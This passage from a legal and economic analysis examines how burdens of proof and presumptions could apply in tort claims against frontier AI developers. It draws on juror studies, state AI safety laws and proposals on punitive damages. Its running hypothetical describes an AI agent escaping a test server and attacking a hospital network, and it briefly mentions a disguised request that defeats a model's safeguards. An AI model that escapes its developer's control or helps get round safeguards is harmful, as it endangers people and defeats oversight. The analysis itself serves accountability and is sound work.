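| Rebuttable presumption | 29 | 18 | 29 |
| Burden shifting | 22 | 34 | 36 |

When only 20 of the 100 claims are well founded, burden shifting goes from best to worst. It still makes 40% of blameless developers pay, but there are now 80 of them instead of 40, and few well-founded claims that it could keep from failing. The ordinary rule's errors fall from 50 to 20, but only because it rejects most claims of both kinds and most claims are now unfounded. At these rates, burden shifting makes the fewest errors if at least 48 of the 100 claims are well founded, the ordinary rule if no more than 15 are, and the presumption if the number is in between.

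In the last column the mix of claims is the same as at the start, but the evidence is worse. Burden shifting works well only if careful developers can prove they were careful. They may be unable to if they kept no records or if nobody can explain what the model did. Once 23 of the 40 blameless developers cannot prove their case, burden shifting makes as many errors as the presumption.

### Should both errors count the same?

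Adding up the errors treats a wrong award and a wrong denial as equally bad. If a wrong award is instead *k* times as bad, then with 60 well-founded claims and the original success rates, burden shifting scores 6 + 16*k* and the presumption scores 24 + 5*k*. A lower score is better, so burden shifting beats the presumption only if *k* is below about 1.6. If *k* is above 8, the ordinary rule has the lowest score of all. Someone who thinks an uncompensated injury is worse than a mistaken award against a large company would set *k* below 1, which increases burden shifting's advantage.

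American judges usually say that, in civil cases, mistakenly holding a defendant liable is as bad as mistakenly clearing one. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) collects such statements and finds very little reasoning behind them. A doctor deciding whether to operate considers whether the patient is more than 50% likely to have the disease, but also how much the operation would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one.

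Kaplow argues that the law should decide how strong evidence must be by looking at how that requirement affects what people do before anyone sues. Accepting weaker evidence deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, because people have more reason to fear being wrongly held liable. The best threshold depends on how many acts of each kind it would deter and what society would gain or lose as a result. Weak evidence should be enough when the harm is extreme, it is easy to deter, and little useful activity is at risk, while courts should demand strong evidence when all three conditions are reversed.

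On this view, the error rate in court can be a misleading measure of a rule. Kaplow observes that if the law deterred all wrongdoing, every remaining finding of liability would be mistaken. If burden shifting led developers to prevent half of the careless break-ins, for example, the courts would hear 30 well-founded claims and 40 unfounded ones and make 3 + 16 = 19 errors. The error rate would rise from 22% to 27%, although 30 fewer people would be injured.

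Kaplow writes about how strong the evidence must be, not which side must supply it, but the argument carries over because presumptions and burden shifts both let claimants win with less evidence. The model's division of acts into harmful and benign ones fits frontier AI less well, because releasing a capable agent may help millions of people and also lead to an attack on a hospital, and the developer cannot know in advance which runs will go wrong. A rule meant to deter such attacks may therefore discourage useful work as well, and it may not deter much if the damages exceed what the developer could pay. The model fits narrower conduct better. For example, making developers prove that they had disconnected their test environments from the internet would discourage very little valuable activity.

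### The cost of proving a fact

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, base their analysis on the cost of litigation. They use "burden of proof" to mean what lawyers call the burden of production. In their model, the party with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favourable, and the other party presents nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the developer was careless, *C*ₚ the patient's cost of proving it, and *C*_d the developer's cost of proving that it was careful. Giving the patient the burden costs *q* × *C*ₚ on average, and giving it to the developer costs (1 − *q*) × *C*_d. The court should give the burden to the party for whom this average cost is lower.

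The formula explains why claimants normally bear the burden. Hay and Spier suppose that the claimant's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's and that 90% of defendants obey the law. The claimant should then bear the burden unless the known facts of the accident are at least six times as likely after a breach as without one. A surgical instrument left inside a patient would probably meet that test, while an unsuccessful operation would not.

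The answer changes when one side has nearly all the evidence. Suppose the hospital patient would have to spend $3 million on lawyers, experts and searches to prove what the developer could prove for $300,000. If 90% of developers are careful, the developer should bear the burden even if the break-in is no evidence of whether the developer was careful, because 0.1 × $3 million ($300,000) is more than 0.9 × $300,000 ($270,000). Disclosure does not remove the difference in cost. Hay and Spier count disclosure as a cost of proof, and point out that a claimant may rationally search a file that the defendant knows is useless.

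These results depend on the assumption that both sides can obtain the evidence, know what it contains, and would settle the issue by presenting it. The right side then wins whoever bears the burden, so the burden affects only the expense. For the same reason, the model predicts that moving the burden won't change how careful developers are if the legal standard of care is efficient. In the hospital case, the patient does not know what the evidence contains and the developer's records no longer exist, so the burden decides who wins. The model therefore supports shifting the burden on facts that developers can record at little expense, such as network settings. It gives much less support for shifting the burden on why an AI model behaved as it did, which may be impossible to prove no matter how much a developer spends.

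Hay and Spier also argue that burden shifting could increase the share of claims that are unfounded. A blameless developer that would have to spend $300,000 on its defence has reason to settle for anything less, which gives people with unfounded claims a reason to sue. A legislature might adopt burden shifting because 60 of every 100 claims are well founded and then find that the proportion falls.

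### Effort and lawsuits

In *A Theory of Legal Presumptions*, Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2000) study that trade-off by treating a presumption as a setting that determines how much weight the court gives to each side's evidence. A strong presumption in favour of defendants stops lawsuits altogether but encourages defendants to be lazy. A strong presumption in favour of claimants has the opposite effects, and a moderate one leaves some lawsuits and some laziness. They show that whether a strong or moderate presumption is best depends on how much society values the defendant's effort, how much it costs to sue, and how much more easily diligent defendants can defend themselves than lazy ones.

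Frontier AI most threatens the diligent defendant's advantage. In the first error table, 90% of careless developers and 40% of blameless ones pay under burden shifting, so a sued developer is 50 percentage points less likely to pay if it is blameless. Under the ordinary rule the difference is only 15 points (20% against 5%). But if 30 of the 40 blameless developers cannot prove their case, 75% of them pay under burden shifting, and the difference there also falls to 15 points. Developers then pay much more than under the ordinary rule, but the likely outcome of a suit gives them no more reason to be careful. Better records and better ways of testing models would restore the advantage.

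Other economists doubt that the burden needs to move at all. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, the incentive effect is greatest if the *other* party bears the burden. That would mean leaving it with the patient. The 50-point difference above comes from invented success rates, so it cannot refute this result, but it does show that the case for burden shifting depends on careful developers being able to prove their care more often than careless ones can fake it. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) gives more support to the ordinary preponderance standard than to either side. In its model, where evidence is imperfect and the parties may distort it, that standard can still produce efficient care when combined with the usual rules on excluding evidence. It can also produce inefficient results,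 which telling courts who bears the burden helps to avoid.

### Do jurors follow the instructions?

All these comparisons assume that jurors respond to the rule they are given. The evidence on that is mixed. Most of it concerns how strong the proof must be, because few experiments have moved the burden of proof from one side to the other.

Schwartz and Seaman (2013), in *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation*, had 500 American adults recruited online read a short account of a dispute over a golf patent and decide whether the patent was invalid. Of those told that the challenger had to prove invalidity by "clear and convincing" evidence, 27.1% found the patent invalid, compared with 38.3% of those given the ordinary civil standard, preponderance of the evidence. Another group was given the stricter standard and reminded that the patent office had never seen some of the evidence, and 43.6%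 found the patent invalid. That rate was not statistically significantly different from the rate under the ordinary standard, so the reminder may have offset the whole effect of the stricter standard. A judge's comment about a developer's missing logs might likewise matter as much as the formal burden.

Earlier research reviewed by Schwartz and Seaman suggests many jurors misunderstand the civil standard. In a survey from the early 1970s, the median judge took a preponderance to mean a probability of 54%, while the median juror took it to mean 75%. If jurors demand 75% from whichever side bears the burden, the patient needs a probability above 75% under the ordinary rule but only above 25% once the burden shifts. Shifting the burden would then decide a wide range of cases, although in theory it matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. The shift would help the patient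 even if three companies had shared the server. However, the 75% figure is uncertain because only 69 jurors answered that question.

Stating the standard as a percentage might correct the misunderstanding. In 1985 experiments that Schwartz and Seaman also describe, Kagehiro and Stanton found that students' verdicts varied significantly with the standard only when the instructions expressed it as a number. But *Jurors' Use of Standards of Proof in Decisions about Punitive Damages* tested standards expressed in words and in numbers, using summaries of two personal injury trials, and found that mock jurors tended to ignore them. They held defendants liable just as often when the claimant had to prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt.

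The study that comes closest to testing a shifted burden of proof offers little encouragement to people who favor shifting it. In *The Gross Beast of Burden of Proof*, Sherwyn and Heise (2010) showed Cornell undergraduates a video of lawyers arguing over a man's claim that his employer had refused to promote him because of his national origin. The students then heard different instructions.

| What the instructions required | Students who awarded damages |
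|---|---|
| The employee must prove that he would otherwise have been promoted | 17 of 133 (13%) |
| The employee must prove that his origin was a motivating factor | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| The same, but the employer escapes damages by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway | 9 of 142 (6%) |

Putting a burden on the employer did not increase the number of awards. Of the 142 students in the last group, 57 found that national origin had played a part, but 48 of those 57 then accepted the employer's defence. The second question seems to have let them criticise the employer without making it pay damages. They did not know that, under the actual law, their answers would have made it pay the employee's legal costs. The experiment changed what the employee had to prove as well as which side had the burden of proof, and the students decided alone, without the discussion a real jury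 would have. Still, it suggests that jurors could find an easy compromise if a verdict form had them decide first whether the developer's agent attacked the hospital, and then whether the developer has proved that it took care.

Experiments on missing evidence are smaller. In *Voices From an Empty Chair* (Webster, King and Kassin, 1991), 50 people read about a criminal trial in which a defence witness failed to appear. When the prosecutor suggested holding this against the defence, they became less favourable to the defence if the witness was central to the case, but more favourable if the witness was peripheral. A patient's lawyer should therefore complain about the connection logs but not about trivial gaps.

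Jurors can also consider how likely a search was to find something. In *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence*, mock juries heard that investigators had found no gunshot residue on a defendant, and they were less likely to convict when the test would probably have detected any residue. So a developer that has searched its logs and found no trace of the hospital should explain how complete those logs are.

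The wording of a presumption may also matter. In *Provisional Assumptions* (2022), mock jurors asked to assume that neither side had insurance showed less interest in insurance than those given the standard instruction not to consider it. If this carries over to presumptions, a judge would do better to tell jurors to assume that the developer's agent entered the network than to tell them not to speculate about what the deleted logs contained.

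## Choosing the facts that trigger the rule in catastrophic-risk claims

In the hypothetical comparison of 100 claims, burden shifting went from the best rule to the worst when only 20 of the claims were well founded. A legislature can't control who sues, but it can limit burden shifting to claims in which some further fact, the trigger, suggests fault.

Suppose the trigger is present in 70% of claims where the developer was at fault and in 10% of the others. Of the 100 claims, 14 well-founded ones and 8 unfounded ones would then have the trigger. If the burden shifts only in those 22 claims and the ordinary rule governs the other 78, the same assumed success rates produce 13 errors, compared with 34 when the burden shifts in every claim and 18 under the best rule without a trigger.

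### Four tests for a trigger

The two percentages matter because of their ratio, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(trigger | fault) ÷ P(trigger | no fault)

The likelihood ratio here is 70% ÷ 10%, or 7. Multiplying the initial odds of fault by this ratio gives the odds once the trigger is known. If 20 of 100 claims are well founded, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 7 to 4, a probability of 64%. A ratio of 7 makes fault more likely than not whenever the starting probability is above one in eight. A fact that is true of every frontier developer has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds, so it can only define which developers the rule covers.

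A good trigger should also pass three tests. Outsiders must be able to prove it, or it only adds another fact that claimants cannot prove. It should be hard for a developer to avoid without becoming safer. And it should not punish safe conduct such as testing, monitoring and reporting. The last two tests protect the ratio over time, because developers will change their behaviour once a trigger becomes law.

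### What the law requires in late 2026

Three American states regulate catastrophic risk from frontier models, and they define it in almost the same way. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

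- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and comply with a framework for managing these risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same structure. Its final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

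Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and became the first state to require annual outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

None of these laws gives victims a claim of their own. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right of action. But all three leave existing remedies in place, so a victim who sues for negligence can still try to use a breach of the statute as evidence.

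That could matter a great deal in California, where section 669 of the Evidence Code already presumes negligence when someone violates a statute and so causes an injury of the kind it was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. This presumption shifts the burden of proof. The developer would argue that SB 53 exists to prevent disasters with more than 50 victims and so does not protect a single hospital patient. The patient could point out that the Act also requires developers to report any loss of control of a model that causes "death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims. This is a good argument if the claim rests on the reporting duty, but a weaker one if it rests on the framework duty, which concerns only catastrophic risk.

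SB 53 shifts the burden of proof for dismissed safety employees, but not for victims of catastrophic harm. If a safety employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This trigger is narrow, and it suggests that the developer was at fault.

Congress may displace all three state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also make large developers hire "independent verification organizations", private bodies federally licensed to check their safety work, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great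 American AI Act* (2026).

In July the sponsors introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to BillTrack50, it would override state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports but preserve state authority in areas such as consumer protection. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026) lists 11 in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it by then.

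A state that tied a presumption to a breach of SB 53 would lose the trigger if Congress displaced SB 53. The state could avoid this by referring instead to any safety framework that state or federal law requires. Whether the presumption itself would survive depends on the final wording of the federal law.

The European Union's AI Act defines the "systemic" risks it covers as risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, with no casualty threshold. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can comply. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, use outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines.

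| Law | Risk covered | Duties that could supply a trigger | Status | Can victims rely on a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Follow own framework; report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 | No separate claim; possible presumption of negligence |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Follow a framework written "in detail"; report within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 | No separate claim; possible evidence of negligence |
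| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | The same | The same as California, but with 72-hour reports and annual outside audits | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | No separate claim; possible evidence of negligence |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risk, with no fixed number | Assess and reduce risk; report serious incidents | Act in force; code voluntary | A breach of the Act may support a presumption of defect; a breach of the code alone does not |
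| FRONTIER Act | As in the states, but also help with cyber weapons | Follow own framework; annual audits; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Before House committees | Depends on the final text |

### Computing power and the size of the harm

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act creates a presumption that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which brings it under the stricter rules on systemic risk. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model is an exception. The three American states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and use it as a definition with no such exception.

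Computing power is a reasonable stand-in for capability, so it makes sense to use it to decide who must follow stricter rules. It doesn't indicate fault, because careful and careless frontier developers all exceed the threshold. Outsiders can usually only estimate how much computing power a developer used. SB 53 directs the state's technology department to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify when it recommends new ones. A developer might also stay below the threshold by training a small model on a larger one's output.

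The size of the harm is easy to prove and hard to manipulate, but its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it is weak evidence that the developer was at fault. Once an agent is inside a hospital network, the number of people it injures depends mostly on the hospital. Size is therefore a better reason to apply a stronger rule to some claims than to suspect the developer. The *kind* of harm can be more informative, as when an agent escapes from its developer's own test, and courts already consider it under *res ipsa loquitur*.

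### Triggers that careful developers would set off

A dangerous capability found in testing is a poor trigger for a presumption of fault, even though the developer knew of the danger and released the model anyway, because the developers most likely to find such a capability are the ones that look for it. Suppose every new frontier model can break into hospital networks, and 90% of careful developers test well enough to notice, compared with 40% of careless ones. The likelihood ratio for carelessness is 40 ÷ 90, or about 0.4, so the finding is evidence that the developer was careful. A presumption of fault based on it would also discourage developers from testing.

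The law can still use the capability itself as the trigger, whoever discovers it. If an independent tester shows that the released version was capable of causing the damage, a court could presume causation, as German law does with factories. The presumption should not affect the question of fault.

Using an earlier near miss of the same kind as the trigger raises a similar problem. Anthropic found its 2026 break-ins by searching its own records, and a developer that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. The trigger should therefore be a developer's failure to fix the cause of a near miss it knew about. Perhaps 35% of developers at fault would have failed in this way, compared with 5% of the others, a ratio of 7.

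State reporting laws capture few near misses. All three states require a loss of control to be reported only if it kills or injures someone, so a break-in that hurt nobody would usually go unreported. The FRONTIER Act would drop that condition. Until it or a similar law passes, claimants depend on what developers choose to publish or on outsiders who noticed the problem themselves.

Refusing outside evaluation is easier to prove, because the rejected evaluator can testify. SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in their risk assessments, though it does not require outside evaluation. A developer with something to hide has reason to refuse, but so does one that doubts an evaluator's security. If 50% of developers at fault and 20% of the others refuse, refusal is only 2.5 times as likely among those at fault. That ratio would rise if the rule counted only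 refusals of licensed evaluators that had accepted strict confidentiality terms, since few careful developers would turn them away.

### Broken promises and late reports

A developer that breaks its own safety framework has failed to meet a standard it chose. Suppose 40% of developers at fault have broken a relevant commitment, compared with 5% of those not at fault. Such a breach would then be eight times as common among developers at fault, the highest ratio of any candidate trigger here.

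Outsiders can currently prove such a breach only when it leaves visible traces, but the Illinois audits should help. The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires the auditor to describe any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. After a few years, these reports would also show how often developers depart from their frameworks when nothing goes wrong. A legislature needs that figure for the denominator of the ratio, although with so few frontier developers the estimate would be rough.

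Late or missing incident reports are less useful. A developer files the report after the attack, so a late report is weak evidence of how careful the developer was beforehand. A ratio of 2 (30% against 15%) seems generous. Outsiders also can't easily tell that a report is late, because all three states exempt these reports from public-records requests and publish only anonymised summaries.

The deadlines can also reward developers for not investigating. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts for a developer that does not investigate. New York's 72-hour period can start earlier, when the developer learns facts that would justify a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The European code gives signatories two days to report after they become aware that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.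 A late report should support an adverse inference about evidence lost during the delay, but not a presumption that the safeguards were defective.

Missing logs can trigger the rule only where the law requires logs, and none of the three state laws requires records of what agents do.

The percentages in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the tests work.

| Trigger | Can outsiders prove it? | Rate if at fault ÷ rate if not | Can a developer game it? | Does it punish safe conduct? | Best use |
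|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Only by estimate | 100% ÷ 100% = 1 | Yes, by staying under the threshold | No | Deciding who is covered |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | Yes, if published | 40% ÷ 90% = 0.4 | Yes, by not testing | Yes | Evidence of causation, not fault |
| Breach of a specific published commitment | Sometimes; more often once audits begin | 40% ÷ 5% = 8 | Yes, by promising less | It discourages specific promises | Presuming fault |
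| Late or missing incident report | Rarely | 30% ÷ 15% = 2 | Yes, by not investigating | No | Supporting an adverse inference |
| Known near miss left unrepaired | Yes, if someone published or reported it | 35% ÷ 5% = 7 | Partly, by not looking | Little | Presuming fault |
| Refusal of outside evaluation | Yes | 50% ÷ 20% = 2.5 | Yes, by choosing a lenient evaluator | Sometimes | Supporting an adverse inference |
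| Missing logs that the law requires | Yes, once the claimant asks for them | 50% ÷ 10% = 5 | Not easily | No | Presuming what the logs would have shown |
| Size of the harm | Yes | About 1 | No | No | Deciding which claims qualify |

A broken commitment and an unrepaired near miss score best as signs of fault, but each is absent from most cases in which the developer was at fault. A statute could let either one trigger the rule. If the two occur independently, 61% of developers at fault would have at least one, compared with about 10% of developers not at fault, a ratio still above 6. Requiring both would raise the ratio to 56 but would help only 14% of victims with good claims.

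Any trigger the legislature chooses must match the harm. For example, breaking a promise to guard against biological weapons does not suggest that a developer was careless about network connections.

### The hospital case

These triggers do little to identify the agent, so suppose that connection logs have already linked it to the developer. Suppose also that the developer promised in its framework to test hacking ability only on machines cut off from the internet. The hospital's traces show that the agent came from one of the developer's test servers over an open connection, which proves the breach without any internal documents. If the probability of fault was 20% before, proof of the breach raises it to 67%, enough to justify a presumption that the developer was careless.

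The claimants may also find that the developer had discovered an open connection in another test two months earlier and left the setting unchanged. A court should not multiply the odds by 7 again, because both facts may come from the same mistake. The earlier discovery can still serve as a substitute if the developer disputes what its framework meant.

The unrepaired fault can also help identify whose agent escaped when two companies share the server. If the fault makes one company's agents five times as likely to escape as the other's, and the companies run equal numbers of tests, the probability that the agent came from that company is five in six.

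The hospital would lose all this help if the legislature copied the states' definition of catastrophic risk, because neither one serious injury nor a $400 million loss meets the threshold. The definition of a reportable incident is a better model, since it covers the patient's injury if the agent was out of control.

### When a criminal uses the model

Suppose a group uses a model's help to make and release a virus, and 200 people die. The death toll exceeds the states' threshold of 50. But the killers acted deliberately, and the developer will argue that their crime, rather than any failure in its safeguards, caused the deaths.

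In American law, a third party's crime does not automatically relieve a defendant of liability. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a defendant can still be liable if the likelihood of that crime was one of the hazards that made its conduct negligent. A developer whose framework discusses biological weapons would find it hard to argue that a biological attack was unforeseeable. The RAISE Act provides that nothing in it prevents a large developer from arguing that another person is responsible. This preserves any existing defence without creating a new one, but a legislature that adds a presumption should state how it affects that defence.

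An unrepaired near miss would be a much better trigger for the rule than the fact that the model helped the attackers. For example, a researcher might have sent the developer a disguised request that defeated its safeguards, and the attackers might have used the same trick two months later. The researcher's dated message would prove that the developer knew about the weakness, and the attackers' transcript, if recovered, would show that the trick still worked. The model's help cannot be the trigger because it will be present in nearly every claim that reaches a court, including claims against careful developers whose safeguards the attackers evaded.

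That would justify presuming fault, but not causation as well. If there is a 67% chance that the developer was careless and a 50% chance that better safeguards would have stopped the attackers, the chance that both are true is about one in three. Causation should have its own trigger, such as a transcript in which the model gave the attackers exactly the kind of help that the developer had promised to block. The developer could still try to show that the attackers would have succeeded without that help.

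A causation rule will need to define what counts as help available elsewhere. The states exclude information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a library book counts as an alternative source but a rival's chatbot does not. The FRONTIER Act keeps this exclusion but also limits weapons assistance to help that is "not publicly available", which would let a developer argue that a rival's public model offered the same help. A causation rule should follow the states. Otherwise, two developers that each released a dangerous model could both avoid the rule by pointing to the other's model.

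The state and federal definitions also differ on cyberattacks by criminals. If a person directs a model throughout an attack on a power grid, the state laws probably do not cover the attack, because their cyberattack category includes only attacks without meaningful human oversight. The federal bill would cover the attack if the model helped develop or release a cyber weapon. A state that wants its presumption to apply to such attacks will have to add them to its definition.

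### Vague promises

A presumption based on published commitments gives developers a reason to commit to very little, and current law largely lets them. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 noted that it did "not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans, and the final version still only requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic. New York's requirement to describe the approach "in detail" is somewhat better. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the states' most ambitious bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law, so legislators may have had to accept loose requirements to pass anything.

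Suppose one developer promises that two engineers will check every test machine's network connection, and another promises "appropriate containment". The checks cut the yearly chance of a $400 million break-in from 4% to 3%. With the presumption, victims can prove a breach of the specific promise and win 75% of the time, compared with 25% against the vague promise.

| Promise | Expected harm per year | Developer expects to pay | Developer expects to pay if vagueness gives no advantage |
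|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers check every connection | $12 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| "Appropriate containment" | $16 million | $4 million | $12 million |

The vague developer causes more harm than the specific one but pays less than half as much. If victims win 75% of the time against either developer, as the last column assumes, a developer is better off being specific.

The simplest way to do this is for the court to default to a regulator's minimum standard when a framework contains no checkable commitment on a subject. The FRONTIER Act would provide one by giving a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. Those requirements would also have to be specific, because a rule that every framework must "address containment" would replace the developer's vague language with the regulator's.

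Until such standards exist, a court could check whether most other developers' frameworks make a specific promise where the defendant's is vague. This test is less reliable, because developers that expected it might all promise less. Using the strictest promise in the industry as the benchmark would be worse, since every developer would then have reason to discourage its competitors from making strict promises.

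Rewarding publication alone would make the problem worse. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A careless developer with a vague protocol would then be better off than under ordinary negligence law.

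Audits that check only compliance do not solve the problem, because a vague framework is easy to comply with. The federal bill's licensed verifiers would also judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate. A legislature could then apply the rule when a developer fails to make a correction that the verifier recommended, so that the trigger does not depend on terms the developer wrote.

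One difficulty with this is that the bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer can always predict enormous benefits. Another is that a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction. Verifiers would therefore have reason to recommend every correction they could think of. If 80% of developers at fault and 60% of the others had a recommendation outstanding, the ratio would fall to 1.3. The trigger should cover only corrections that the verifier had marked as necessary and whose deadline had passed.

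Claimants would also need to find out about the recommendation, but according to PolicyRisk, the bill would exempt verifiers' reports to the government from freedom-of-information requests. A presumption statute could require the verifier to tell the court, in confidence, whether any necessary correction on the subject of the claim was overdue on the day of the attack.

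## Placing the burden on developers before any harm occurs

All the rules discussed so far take effect after a model has harmed someone. They make developers more careful only if developers expect to pay for the harm they cause, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any developer could pay.

### Harm the developer could not pay for

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage. It can pay at most 5% of the loss, however easy its liability is to prove. Suppose also that a precaution would halve the yearly chance of this disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution would prevent an expected $5 billion of harm a year (0.5% × $1 trillion) but save the developer only $250 million (0.5% × $50 billion), so a developer that considers only its own money would spend no more than $250 million a year on it. If victims could prove their claims only a quarter of the time,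 that limit would fall to $62.5 million. Making liability certain to be proved would therefore quadruple the developer's incentive to take the precaution, but the incentive would still be only a twentieth of the expected harm prevented.

Some developers are worth much more than $50 billion, but that value reflects expected profits, which would be small for a company that had just caused a trillion-dollar disaster. Insurance may not cover the remaining damages. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). After the worst disasters, courts might not be functioning. Even when courts are functioning, judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think "enormous"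 liability unfair, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would therefore choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. But they would rather have both, because courts can adapt to new technology without waiting for a regulator to update its rules, and many courts are harder for an industry to capture than one agency.

### Weil's punitive damages

In a 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic risk, Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still can. When a model causes a smaller injury in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages (a sum beyond compensation) for the larger risk.

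Let *P* be the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, *A* the most the developer could pay, and *n* the number of related smaller claims that succeed each year. Ordinary liability leaves *P* × (*H* − *A*) of expected harm uncovered, so each smaller claim should carry punitive damages of

*P* × (*H* − *A*) ÷ *n*.

With a 0.1% chance of the trillion-dollar disaster and ten successful claims a year, the added damages are 0.001 × $950 billion ÷ 10, or $95 million per claim. If the hospital patient's injury is worth $2 million, the developer pays $97 million. The developer can avoid most of this by fixing the flaw, which also makes the disaster less likely.

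Weil's proposal faces obstacles in American law. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, a requirement that Weil would drop. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and the award in this example is more than 47 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and that potential harm counts only if it threatened the claimant. Most victims of the imagined catastrophe would not be parties to the patient's lawsuit. A legislature might avoid these limits by making developers pay the state a fee for each serious near miss.

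Nobody knows *P*, either. The right award is about $9.5 million if the true chance is 0.01% and $950 million if it is 1%, and a claimant could hardly prove which is correct. A statute could set a default value for *P* and let the developer prove a lower one, which would at least give the developer a reason to measure the risk.

The scheme also depends on smaller claims arising before a catastrophe. A model that helps people make a virus might contribute to a hundred failed attempts that harm no one, and then to one that kills millions. Developers would have more reason to hide near misses or settle them quietly. The most dangerous developers would again be unable to pay in full, because at a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe the awards would total $95 billion, nearly twice what the developer is worth.

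### Drugs and chemicals

American drug law avoids these problems by making a company prove its case before it sells a drug. An earlier version of the law, passed in 1938, required a company to submit evidence that its drug was safe, but let it start selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time, normally within 60 days. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. While the company was still trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children.

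Before 1962, a drug could reach the market with questions about it unanswered. Congress reversed that default in 1962. A company now needs the FDA's approval, and must show that the drug is safe and, by "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, that it works. If the FDA has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, it must refuse approval.

Requiring approval before sale would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins, which happened while developers were testing their models. The FDA's rule for human trials is a closer parallel because it applies before testing. A company that wants to give people an unapproved drug must submit its evidence and wait 30 days, and may then begin the trial unless the FDA objects.

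The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, has an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data, with more required for larger quantities. Without a registration, it cannot legally make or sell the substance in the EU.

In practice this is closer to a burden of production than a burden of persuasion. The agency checks that each file is complete but examines only some for quality. Many of those it has examined lacked required data, and the companies could generally keep selling while they supplied it. To restrict an ordinary chemical, the authorities must show that it poses an unacceptable risk. The company bears the burden of persuasion only for substances on a special list of very dangerous ones. For these, it must show that it controls the risk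 adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

A law that only required AI developers to file a safety report before release would resemble REACH registration. A developer could comply by filing a long report, even if it convinced no one that the system was safe.

### Safety cases and Article 52

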